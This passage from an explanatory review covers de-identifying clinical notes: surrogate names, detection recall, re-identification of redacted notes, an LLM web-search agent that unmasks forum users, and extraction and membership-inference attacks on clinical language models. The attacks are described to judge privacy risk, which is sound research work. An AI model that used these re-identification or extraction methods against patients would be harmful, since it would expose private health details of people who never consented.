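The surrogates need to be consistent, because a researcher couldn't follow Calloway from one visit to the next if she got a new name in every note. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Stanford that uses a secret key and the real name to pick a surrogate from a fixed list. Calloway therefore always becomes Marian Holt, and the hospital doesn't need to store a table linking the two names. The tool also moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 180 in either direction. Calloway's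 have all moved by 23 days, so a return visit two weeks later would still appear two weeks after the first.

The scheme can give two patients the same surrogate, which happened to about 3% of names in a test of 20,000. Anyone who obtains the key can also compute the surrogate for a particular name and search for it. The tool produces its false record numbers by encrypting the real ones. HHS says that Safe Harbor generally requires hospitals to remove codes derived from patient information, but that an expert can approve them, so a hospital using this method may need an Expert Determination.

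Surrogates also help to hide the identifiers that the software misses. Suppose it misses one of ten names in a note. That name is obviously real if the software replaced the other nine with blanks, but a reader can't easily pick it out if the software replaced them with invented names. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". Posada and colleagues cite earlier work for the effect but did not test it on their own tool. It probably works less well when the software misses only one mention of a patient's name, since a reader may notice that the same patient has two different names.

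### What 99% recall leaves behind

Researchers score the software on notes in which the identifiers have already been marked, usually by people. Recall is the share of the marked identifiers that the software finds. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are identifiers. If a set of notes contains 1,000 identifiers and the software flags 1,100 items, 990 of them correctly, its recall is 99% and its precision is 90%.

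Software with 99% recall still misses many identifiers in a large archive. If each note has ten identifiers, 100,000 notes contain a million, and the software misses about 10,000. The chance that it finds all ten in a given note is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so about 9.6% of notes would retain at least one.

| Recall | Identifiers left in 100,000 notes | Notes that keep at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | 40.1% |
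| 99% | 10,000 | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname once may miss it throughout the note. The same 10,000 identifiers would then be in fewer notes. The risk to one patient also grows with the length of their record. A patient with ten such notes has about a 63% chance that at least one identifier remains.

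Ten identifiers per note is a round figure. The test sets described below range from less than one identifier in a typical nursing note to about 59 in a discharge summary. At 59 per note, 99% recall would leave at least one identifier in about 45% of notes.

Recall figures also depend on how researchers count. The Stanford team counted an identifier as found only if the software marked at least 80% of it and gave it the right category. Their tool's recall on Stanford notes was 88% by that rule, but 99% when they measured the share of identifying text it had marked, regardless of category. Overall recall can also obscure the worst errors, because dates often outnumber names but a leftover name usually does more harm.

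### Identifiers that only the hospital recognises

Staff at Texas Children's Hospital write "TCH" for the hospital, refer to buildings by name and leave four-digit pager numbers in their notes. General-purpose software is unlikely to recognise these as identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested software on 100 notes from the hospital's cancer service, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. With a prompt based on HIPAA's 18 categories, the best of eight language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of them. An older Stanford tool found 76%, and a trained recogniser called OpenMed found 80%.

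Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local. When the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61, but its precision fell from 88% to 81% because it also began to remove clinical content. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 83%, with recall at 97%. None of the 14 more elaborate setups the researchers tried, such as having one model check another's work, scored higher than a single pass with this prompt on their combined measure of recall and precision.

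The answer key also missed identifiers. Language models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers, although the annotators' training had covered local identifiers. The team then corrected the key for ten notes, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. On those ten notes, recall fell from 97% to 85% with the basic prompt and was 98% with the locally adapted prompt.

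The size of that drop is not typical, because the team chose the ten notes where the models and the key disagreed most. The team also wrote the improved prompts after studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. How much "TCH" reveals is debatable. A researcher who already knows which hospital supplied the notes learns nothing from it, but in a public release it indicates a city, which Safe Harbor does not allow. The basic problem still applies widely, because a recall figure can't account for identifiers that nobody marked.

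### Tools that run inside the hospital

Palacios and colleagues ran their models on Amazon's cloud service under a HIPAA contract. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a toolkit that keeps the notes on one workstation. It combines rules, a trained recogniser and Google's Gemma 4 language model, and removes anything that any of the three flags. If one fails, the toolkit returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a half-cleaned note for a finished one.

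Burkin fixed the main comparisons before the final run. One test used 1,307 intensive-care nursing notes containing 889 identifiers:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Other text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, recogniser and language model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 0.57% |
| Rules and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 0.15% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained recogniser) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 0.33% |
| deid (rules and local word lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 0.18% |
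| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 7.81% |

The full combination missed only ten identifiers and removed less than 1% of the other text. Its precision looks poor because identifiers are so rare in these notes. The deid software, released in 2008, did well partly because its developers built it on these same notes.

The other main test used 494 discharge summaries from MIMIC, in which Burkin had filled the blanks with invented details. The full combination found 95.3% of the 29,023 identifiers, and the Stanford/Penn recogniser found 73.8%. Where the context did not show what had been removed, Burkin filled the blank with a name, and these cases accounted for almost all of the gap. Both found more than 99% of the identifiers in the clearer cases, so the gap may partly reflect how Burkin filled the blanks.

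During development, Burkin also asked the language model to check its own findings, and the model wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. The results come from the toolkit's own developer, and both sets of notes come from one Boston hospital.

### Moving the software to another hospital

Software that finds identifiers well at one hospital often does worse at another. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, assembled 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 marked identifiers. They estimated that running a large model over Stanford's whole archive would cost about $694,000. Instead, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark identifiers in about 13,000 other notes and trained a small model on those notes. The small model found 79% of hospital names in Stanford notes but 39% in notes from a different institution.

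TIDE 2.0 detects identifiers with a recogniser trained in the same way, and its overall recall fell from 88% to 77% between the same two collections. Recall fell from 85% to 56% for phone numbers and from 90% to 64% for record numbers, but only from 88% to 79% for patients' names. The Stanford team suspects that local formats and vocabulary caused the drop, but did not examine the individual misses. Even at Stanford, none of four large language models found more than 66% of place names.

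Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They fine-tuned BERT on American discharge summaries and tested it on Canadian referral letters, then did the reverse, and recall was 98% both times. However, they had filled both collections with fake identifiers from the same program. The test therefore shows that BERT can find identifiers in a new style of note, but not whether it would recognise another hospital's abbreviations and number formats. A hospital can check this by marking the identifiers in a sample of its own notes and measuring recall on them.

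### Medical information deleted by mistake

Precision gives every wrong removal the same weight, although deleting "the" does no harm and deleting a drug name might. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined what several de-identification tools wrongly removed from 2,000 MIMIC discharge summaries and 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta. For three tools on each collection, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong removals.

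The share that changed clinically relevant information ranged from 3% to 89%. For Meta's Llama 3.3, it was 18% in the letters and 50% in the discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of these changes as having a high clinical impact.

These are shares of the mistakes, and the software kept most of the text. If the samples were representative, Llama removed about two clinically relevant words from each referral letter and about 13 from each discharge summary. That might not matter in a count of diabetes cases across thousands of patients, but it could matter a good deal in a study of why patients stop taking a drug. If the software mistook "in 3 months" in Calloway's note for a date, the plan for her next blood test would be lost.

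Replacing identifiers with surrogates, such as made-up names, can make wrongly removed text harder to spot than leaving a blank, which shows that something is missing. If the software mistakes the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname and substitutes "Holt", the note names a disease that doesn't exist, and a model trained on the notes learns from the error.

Automatic checks for useful information lost in de-identification are still weak. One method compares the diagnosis codes predicted from the note before and after de-identification, but a patient's history or job can be removed without changing any code. In the MIMIC notes, its scores had almost no correlation with human reviewers' judgements (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Aghakasiri and colleagues had a language model compare the two versions directly, which raised the correlation to 0.40 in the MIMIC notes and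 0.78 in the referral letters.

### Whose identifiers the software misses

De-identification software trained mostly on common American names may miss more of other patients' identifiers. Zambare and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise identifiers in MIMIC notes with American identifiers, then replaced these with identifiers typical of speakers of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% to 83% for French identifiers, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. If each identifier is missed independently, a note with ten identifiers would have about a 94% chance of keeping at least one at 75% recall, compared with 9.6% at 99% recall.

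The experiment probably does not measure the risk to real patients very precisely. The researchers changed addresses, phone numbers and other details along with the names, but a Bengali-speaking patient in Houston would have a Houston address and phone number. Some of the drop may come from foreign formats that American notes rarely contain. The program that generated the identifiers also had only a small set to draw from for some languages.

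Zambare and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues that varied only patients' names and found significant gaps by race and gender in most of the methods it tested. Zambare and colleagues found smaller gender gaps in their own tests, where recall for men's and women's names mostly differed by less than five percentage points.

More varied training data closed most of the gap. After BERT trained on identifiers from all the language groups, its recall was above 99% for each group, and it stayed above 97% even for a group left out of training. Llama 3.3, working from a prompt without fine-tuning, found at least 95% of identifiers in every group, but it removed more ordinary text than BERT and ran about 200 times more slowly.

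Note length may also put some patients at a disadvantage. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that the combined score for recall and precision fell by 5% to 25% as notes got longer. People with complicated illnesses tend to have longer notes, and more of them, so they may be more likely than healthier patients to have identifiers left in their notes, regardless of their names.

There is little evidence from real identifiers on whether recall differs between groups of patients. The SHIELD team chose notes to cover a range of ages, sexes, races and ethnicities, but their main results give recall by type of identifier, not by patient group. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups because the details needed to define them were among those being removed and had never been extracted. A hospital could make the comparison by linking its test notes to the structured record, which often lists each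 patient's race and sex, and measuring recall for each group before releasing anything.

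## Recognising patients in notes whose identifiers have been removed

Even if the software removes every identifier in Ruth Calloway's note, her old job on the ferries and her husband's death in the harbour fire could still identify her. Such details are quasi-identifiers, which don't name a person but can single one out in combination. Research on them began with tables of coded data, and the American privacy rules still reflect that origin.

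### Linking records by birth date, sex and ZIP code

In a linkage attack, someone matches a dataset without names to another dataset that has them. In the 1990s most American states collected data on hospital stays, which often included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Anyone with both files could look for a voter who matched a hospital record on all three details. If only one person in the area has that combination, the match reveals the patient's name.

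Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

The best-known case is William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Sweeney, then a graduate student, found his record in state employees' hospital data that an insurance agency had released without names. In the usual account, six people in Cambridge shared his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

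Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that this match was much less certain than it sounds. The voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so an unregistered man with the same birth date could have lived in Weld's ZIP code. He puts the chance that Weld was the only man there with that birth date at 62% to 66%. News coverage confirmed the match, because reporters had already published the date of Weld's admission, his tests and his diagnosis.

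Barth-Jones considers this reassuring for ordinary patients, whose hospital stays don't make the news. It is less reassuring when the data are clinical notes, because they often mention events that other people know about.

### What the regulators assumed about free text

HHS cited Sweeney's Cambridge research when it proposed the HIPAA privacy rule in 1999 and again when it issued the final rule. The research helped shape Safe Harbor's limits on dates and ZIP codes. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code are a unique combination for more than 50% of Americans, and that using only birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code reduces this to about 0.04%.

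HHS explained in the Federal Register (2000) that it set the 20,000-person minimum for three-digit ZIP areas because Census Bureau studies suggested this was large enough for a dataset with about six demographic variables. HHS expected de-identified health data to contain few such variables. Some commenters objected that identifiers could be buried in long text fields. HHS replied that free text had little or no value in de-identified data and "would be removed in any case". Hospitals now use the rule, which HHS designed for tables, to release notes.

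In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney explains that any unique combination of details, not just demographics, can link a named source to an unnamed one if it appears in both. For Calloway, the combination could be her old job and the fire.

### Why a redacted note still carries information about identity

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point as a causal argument. A person's identity, which in this paper includes things like address and occupation, influences three kinds of information in a note: the sensitive details that Safe Harbor covers, such as birth date and ZIP code; medical information; and everyday details such as hobbies. Redaction removes only the sensitive details. The other two kinds still give clues to what was removed because they share a cause with it.

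One example is a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage, a form of competitive riding. Even with her birth date and ZIP code removed, a reader can infer that she is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a well-off area.

Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox because removing every clue to identity would also remove the medical content that makes the note worth sharing. The argument seems right, but it shows only that some information about identity has to remain, not how much. If a note reveals only that the patient is an adult woman, she could still be any of more than 100 million Americans.

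### The NYU Langone experiment

To measure the effect, the team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed identifiers with the rule-based tool Philter and set aside the notes of 10% of the patients for testing. They then fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter version of BERT to predict six facts about each patient or note:

- the patient's sex
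- the patient's borough (one of New York's five, or "other")
- whether the patient's ZIP code had an above-median or below-median income
- whether the patient had public or private insurance
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note

They chose these facts as rough substitutes for Sweeney's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and trained a separate copy of BERT to predict each one. The models beat chance on all six, even with only 1,000 training examples. Predictions of the patient's sex were right more than 99.7% of the time, while the month was among the hardest facts to predict.

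For the borough, the team compared how well BERT did with different amounts of information:

| What the model read | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Note with identifiers left in | 82.78 |

AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. The AUC for Brooklyn is based on pairs of patients, one from Brooklyn and one from elsewhere. It is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the Brooklyn patient the higher score for living in Brooklyn. Random guessing gives 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. Each figure in the table is the average AUC across the possible answers.

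The diagnosis alone is a weak clue to a patient's identity, but the rest of the de-identified note adds a lot. Removing the identifiers lowered the AUC by only 4.43 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

That conclusion may be a little too strong. Philter missed about 8.5% of identifiers in Burkin's test on nursing notes, so leftover place names could account for part of the 78.35. The score for notes with identifiers is also surprisingly low, given that a home address would reveal the borough. Many of the notes probably contained no address, and redaction can't make much difference to those. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how well redaction protects someone whose address was in the note.

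### From six guesses to one patient

A borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more, so the experiment needed a second stage. The simulated attacker searches a database of patients for everyone who fits the six predictions, then picks one of them at random. The chance of success is:

P(re-identification) = P(right group) × P(right person, given the right group)

The second term is 1 divided by the number of people in the group. Suppose a note belongs to one of 1,000 patients. If the predictions lead to the right group 40% of the time, and that group has 20 people, the chance of picking the right patient is 0.40 × 1/20, or 2%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess.

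The attacker can also hedge by accepting, say, the two most likely boroughs instead of one. If this raised the chance that the group included the patient to 60% but enlarged the group to 50 people, the overall chance of identifying the patient would fall to 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues tested all 5,760 combinations of hedging levels across the six attributes.

The highest risk found was 0.34%, or about 1 in 294. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values reached 0.0091% at best, about 37 times lower. The attack covered about 17,000 patients, so a 0.34% risk means roughly 58 correct identifications and nearly 17,000 wrong ones. A random draw gives the attacker no way to tell which are correct.

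### How far to trust the 0.34%

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. The simulated attacker holds a complete database of the patients, including the dates of their notes and their type of insurance. Jiang and colleagues mention voter lists as a source of outside data, but voter lists contain neither. The database would more likely come from the hospital, an insurer or a data breach. The attacker also needs notes with known answers to train the models. The 0.34% figure is the best result from thousands of settings, whereas a real attacker would have to choose one setting without knowing the results. The 37-fold comparison is fairer, because the baseline figure is also a maximum.

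Other assumptions make the attack weaker than it could be. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The attack also used only the six predictions made from the note, so Calloway's job and the harbour fire would have counted only as clues to facts like her borough. The researchers therefore describe their estimate as a conservative lower bound. That description is reasonable for an attacker with the same database and a better model, but not for one without the database.

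The paper's national estimate is unsound. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and say that accepting such a risk would mean exposing over 800,000 people. The multiplication gives about 945,000, but the more serious problem is that the rate depends on how many people the attacker must search. A pool of 278 million is about 16,000 times larger than the one in the experiment. If the same six attributes divided the country about as finely as they divide NYU's patients, each matching group would also be about 16,000 times larger, and the chance of picking the right person from it would be 16,000 times smaller. The expected number of correct identifications would therefore stay at about 58.

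To reach a figure near 945,000, an attacker would need to know which pool of 17,000 patients each note came from and have a complete database for every pool. An attacker could realistically know the source of a single hospital's data, since researchers usually name the hospital, but this is hard to imagine for the whole country.

### The 2024 test at Weill Cornell

An earlier experiment produced a much higher figure. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, tested three de-identification tools on the notes of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. They trained two small neural networks, one to convert redacted notes into lists of numbers and the other to convert patient profiles, so that a note and its matching profile had similar numbers. The system then matched each note to the closest profile in a database of several thousand. Even when the most effective tool masked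 over 20% of the text, the system matched 9% of the notes to the right patient.

This attacker had even more information than the one in the NYU experiment. The profiles had up to 14 fields, including birth date, street address and medical record number. The system had also trained on tens of thousands of other notes redacted by the same software, for which it was given the patients' identities. The researchers picked notes that contained many of the profile details, because accuracy was only 5% when they took each patient's first note. The 9% therefore probably overstates the risk for a typical note, even from an attacker with this much information.

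Quasi-identifiers explained about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes. In one case, the patient was the only person in the database with a particular age, sex and city of origin. Identifiers that the software had missed may explain some of the other correct matches.

The system also sometimes chose the wrong patient with at least 95% confidence, even though the note still showed an address or a record number. A current model with the same access would probably do better.

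Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, instead tried to restore the removed text. Their system searches background documents for relevant passages, then has a language model guess each missing piece. It recovered up to 80% of the masked text and did better with more background documents, though in the easiest setting these included the original text. The clinical notes in the test were synthetic (298 notes on 85 invented patients), so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it would succeed on real records.

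### Identifying people with a web search

All of these attackers needed something like a hospital's own data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model can do with public information. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names, links and usernames from summaries of their posts. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and declined to guess for almost all the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were correct. This cost $1 to $4 per person.

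The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. They had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

In a third test, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software narrowed the accounts to 100 candidates, and language models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. At a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. At a threshold where 90% were right, the share it found fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68% in a pool of 1,000 to 55% in the full pool.

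None of these people were patients, and the test made them fairly easy to find. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide. The summaries in the first test could include employers and the names of people the user knew, most of which Safe Harbor would remove from a note. Many patients have also written very little online that could be matched to a note. The paper cites other research in which language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, which may resemble clinical notes more than forum posts do.

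Still, the method removes two of the obstacles that protected patients in the earlier experiments. It doesn't need a hospital database, and it can leave a patient unidentified when the evidence is weak. Someone who identifies only 1% of the patients in a dataset but knows which answers are right could do more harm than someone who guesses every patient's identity without knowing which guesses are right.

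| Experiment | What the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Hospital data with birth date, sex and ZIP code; a voter list | 87% of Americans probably unique |
| Morris and colleagues | Detailed patient profiles; tens of thousands of redacted notes with known patients | 9% of notes matched |
| Jiang and colleagues | A complete patient database; notes with known answers | 0.34% chance per patient at best |
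| Lermen and colleagues | Web search and a commercial language model | 67% of forum users identified, with 90% of answers right |

The percentages are not comparable because the experiments used different people, pools and definitions of success. None tested a current AI agent with web search on real de-identified notes, the combination that matters most for a public release of notes. Such a test would be hard to run ethically, since sending the notes to a hosted model could itself be a breach, but a hospital could do it with volunteers and a model on its own machines.

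### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

When HHS wrote the HIPAA rule, it considered setting a fixed limit on the probability of identification, such as 1%, but said in the Federal Register that this would be premature. It accepted that about 4% of records might be unique on six census variables in an average three-digit ZIP area. It expected the actual risk of identification to be much lower, because few public databases would have matching details and few people would try with such poor odds.

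Barth-Jones thinks the evidence since then supports that judgement. He describes a 2011 study for HHS in which statisticians used an expensive commercial database to try to identify patients in about 15,000 records that met the Safe Harbor standard. The hospital system checked their matches and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records. He also points out that very few people are known to have been harmed by a verified re-identification, while nearly everyone benefits from research on de-identified data. Blurring the data further can distort the results of that research.

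The 2011 study and the 0.04% estimate make a strong case that patients are hard to re-identify in structured data with the precise dates and locations removed, but they are little guide to the risk from a note that describes a patient's job and her husband's death. Attacks have also become cheaper. In 2012 Barth-Jones described re-identification as expensive and requiring serious computer and mathematical skills, but Lermen and colleagues' agent costs a few dollars per person.

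Legal penalties deter some attackers, but HIPAA does not reach all of them. HHS told commenters in 2000 that it could not stop outsiders from re-identifying data, because it had authority only over the organisations that HIPAA covers. If a hospital or its contractor identifies a patient in de-identified data, the record becomes protected again. A data use agreement can forbid recipients to re-identify patients, but HHS doesn't require one for de-identified data. Some other laws go further. The UK made it an offence in 2018 to re-identify personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, with some exceptions, and California bans the re-identification of de-identified patient data in most circumstances. These laws probably work well against universities and companies, which have a lot to lose. They are less likely to stop an abusive former partner, who needs to identify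 only one person and may never be caught.

The main objection to relying on a low average is that the risk varies widely between patients. An average of 0.34% could mean that everyone faces a 0.34% risk, or that 34 patients in 10,000 are certain to be identified and the rest are safe. Barth-Jones's own figures show this variation within one ZIP code, which had so many students that only about 6% of its 20-year-old men would have had a unique birth date, compared with about 62% of men of Weld's age. Sweeney gives the example of an Illinois town where the census recorded only two Black women.

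Jiang and colleagues argue that even a low probability of exposure is a serious breach for patients with rare medical histories or marginalised identities. These patients may be easier to recognise, since a note that mentions a disease affecting 50 people in the country leaves only 50 candidates. They may also suffer more from exposure, as a person with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis could lose a job or a relationship. The argument seems right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they report a single risk for all patients and did not use rare diagnoses to narrow down the candidates.

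They recommend stricter access for riskier data, regular audits, and telling patients that de-identification lowers the risk without guaranteeing anonymity. Controlled access seems reasonable for notes because it limits who can try to match them to patients and makes those people easier to hold responsible. Safe Harbor alone looks like a weak basis for publishing notes openly. Before any release, a hospital could also search for the patients who stand out most and leave out their notes or remove the unusual details. For Calloway, that would mean deleting the ferry and the fire, which a study of diabetes drugs is unlikely to need.

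## What a trained model retains about the patients it learned from

A hospital that doesn't want strangers reading Ruth Calloway's notes could keep them private and share only a model trained on them. Anyone with access to the model can prompt it and read its output, though nobody can find her husband's death by looking through the weights. Whether Calloway's details could appear in the output depends on memorisation. This is hard to measure because a good medical model should be able to predict a lot about patients who weren't in its training data.

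### Telling memorisation from medicine

In one example from *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on coded patient histories was given a prompt that included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the future records it generated. The researchers consider this medical reasoning, because low counts are common in people with HIV. The test is probably a clue too, since doctors often order it to monitor the infection.

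In the other example, a 48-year-old with a history of falls came to the emergency department and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of futures. The researchers flagged this as a possible leak because they saw nothing in the prompt pointing to alcohol. That is debatable, since heavy drinking is a fairly common reason for repeated falls at that age.

A single prediction rarely shows whether a model has memorised a patient's data, so the clearest test is to compare groups. Researchers set aside some patients before training (held-out patients), then give the model the same kind of prompt for them as for the patients it trained on. If the model predicts depression equally often and equally well in both groups, it has learned something general about depression. If it does better on the training patients, the difference in performance is due to memorisation.

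Some details are specific enough to show memorisation without a comparison. A model can predict heart disease from Calloway's age, diabetes and chest tightness using general medical knowledge, but if it continues "retired ferry engineer" with a husband's death in a harbour fire, it almost certainly got that from her note.

### Extraction and membership inference

In an extraction attack, an attacker tries to make the model reproduce text from its training data. The attacker might type the opening of a note and let the model continue it, or generate thousands of notes from a generic prompt and look for ones that seem real.

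In membership inference, the attacker already has some or all of a person's record and wants to know whether the developers trained on it. The simplest method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the attacker scores the record and compares the score with those of similar records that were not in the training data. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek and Yun (2025) tried this attack and a variant that uses paraphrases on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, and found limited but measurable leakage.

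An attacker who already has a patient's record can still learn something their copy leaves out by showing that the record was in a model's training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model only on its HIV patients, and an insurer holds a few of one patient's routine blood tests. If the insurer can show that those tests were in the training data, it learns that the patient has HIV.

How much you learn about a patient from knowing that their records were in the training data depends on who else is in the dataset. Knowing that someone was in MIMIC would tell you that they had been in the emergency department or intensive care at one Boston hospital, while knowing that they were in Foresight's training data would tell you almost nothing, because it covered nearly everyone in England.

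### The Yale experiment

The most detailed evidence on clinical notes comes from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a Yale study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The team used the records of 10,000 people who had visited the emergency department and been inpatients in the Yale New Haven Health System. Each record contained an account of the current illness, its date, relevant laboratory results and a list of diagnoses. The team kept the records identifiable to see directly how much sensitive content a model would retain.

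Fine-tuning two models of 8 billion parameters to suggest diagnoses made both more accurate. One was Meta's Llama 3, and the other was Med-Llama-3, a version with extra training on medical text. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's top suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the start of a training record and let it continue. They counted a match if the continuation shared at least 30 consecutive tokens, roughly 20 words, with the original. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning as a baseline.

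| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Med-Llama-3, before | Med-Llama-3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The high rate in the bottom row assumes an attacker who already has 500 tokens of a record, or about a page. At that length, even the models that had never seen the records matched 7% to 9% of them, probably because notes reuse stock phrases and a long prompt supplies some of those phrases. The top row is more relevant to an outsider, who might have a sentence or two from a letter. Longer matches were rarer. With the longest prompt, about 5.5% of continuations contained 50 identical tokens, compared with 1.6% and 2.4% before fine-tuning.

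The baseline also makes the increase hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the models had not learned how Yale's doctors write. Fine-tuning taught them the hospital's templates and writing habits, which could produce 30-token matches even for Yale patients outside the training data. Comparing the training patients with held-out Yale patients would have shown how much of the increase came from memorizing individuals.

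### What the 3,192 identifiers were

Li and colleagues also searched 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3 for protected health information. A detection tool picked out likely identifiers, and the researchers checked each one against the patient's original record. They confirmed 3,192 identifiers, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations.

This does not mean the model exposed 3,192 patients, because one output can contain several identifiers and the study used a broader definition than HIPAA's, which included the names of clinicians and hospitals. The paper's sample name, invented to replace a real one, is that of a doctor signing a scan report. A radiologist's signature may appear in hundreds of records, which makes it easier to memorise and less revealing. The published counts don't separate patients' names from clinicians' names.

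The ages are also weaker evidence than they look. Notes usually give the patient's age in the first line, which would have been in the prompt, so an age that matches the record doesn't show that the model remembered it. Safe Harbor also lets hospitals keep ages under 90 in de-identified records.

The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original text and found 128 sensitive items that the tool had not reported. They classed 30 of these as protected health information, although 23 were the patient's gender, which Safe Harbor allows. The other 98 fell outside the standard definition and included 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or tobacco use, 34 details about relatives, and 36 test results, symptoms or medications.

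These 98 items matter more for hospitals that de-identify their notes, because the software would have left most of them in. In one of the paper's invented examples, a patient says she can't go on after her father's death. Calloway's low mood since the harbour fire is the same kind of detail.

### Memorisation starts before accuracy peaks

Developers usually train a model for several epochs, or full passes through the same records. A common assumption is that a model learns general patterns first and starts to memorise records only when training goes on too long. If so, a developer could avoid memorisation by ending training when accuracy on held-out patients stops improving.

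The Yale team saved a copy of Med-Llama-3 after each epoch and found that stopping training early only partly works as a way to limit memorisation. Memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so stopping at the fourth would have given up some diagnostic accuracy. Stopping at the seventh still helped, because the share of records with a 30-token match rose from 7.5% to 11.6% between the seventh and tenth epochs while accuracy fell.

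Later training on something else does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron, a medical model trained on clinical guidelines and research papers, on exam questions and compared the guideline passages it could reproduce before and after. They found that 72% of the passages were the same with 50-token prompts and 87% with 500-token prompts. This did no harm because guidelines are public, but a hospital can't assume that fine-tuning a model for a new task will erase patient notes it memorised during an earlier one.

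### Six tests on a model of coded histories

EHR foundation models learn from codes and contain no sentences to repeat, so Tonekaboni and colleagues had to design different tests. They used EHRMamba2, a model trained on the de-identified MIMIC-IV database, and assumed that an attacker could prompt it but not inspect its weights. The six tests measured:

- how closely the codes it generates match the patient's real later codes
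- whether it predicts a sensitive diagnosis when the prompt leaves out every code directly related to that diagnosis
- whether a separate program can find a sensitive diagnosis in the model's embedding (the list of numbers it computes to represent a patient)
- whether its probabilities show that a patient was in the training data
- whether a sensitive prediction disappears when the researchers change a personal detail
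- whether patients with rare conditions, or patients over 85, are at greater risk

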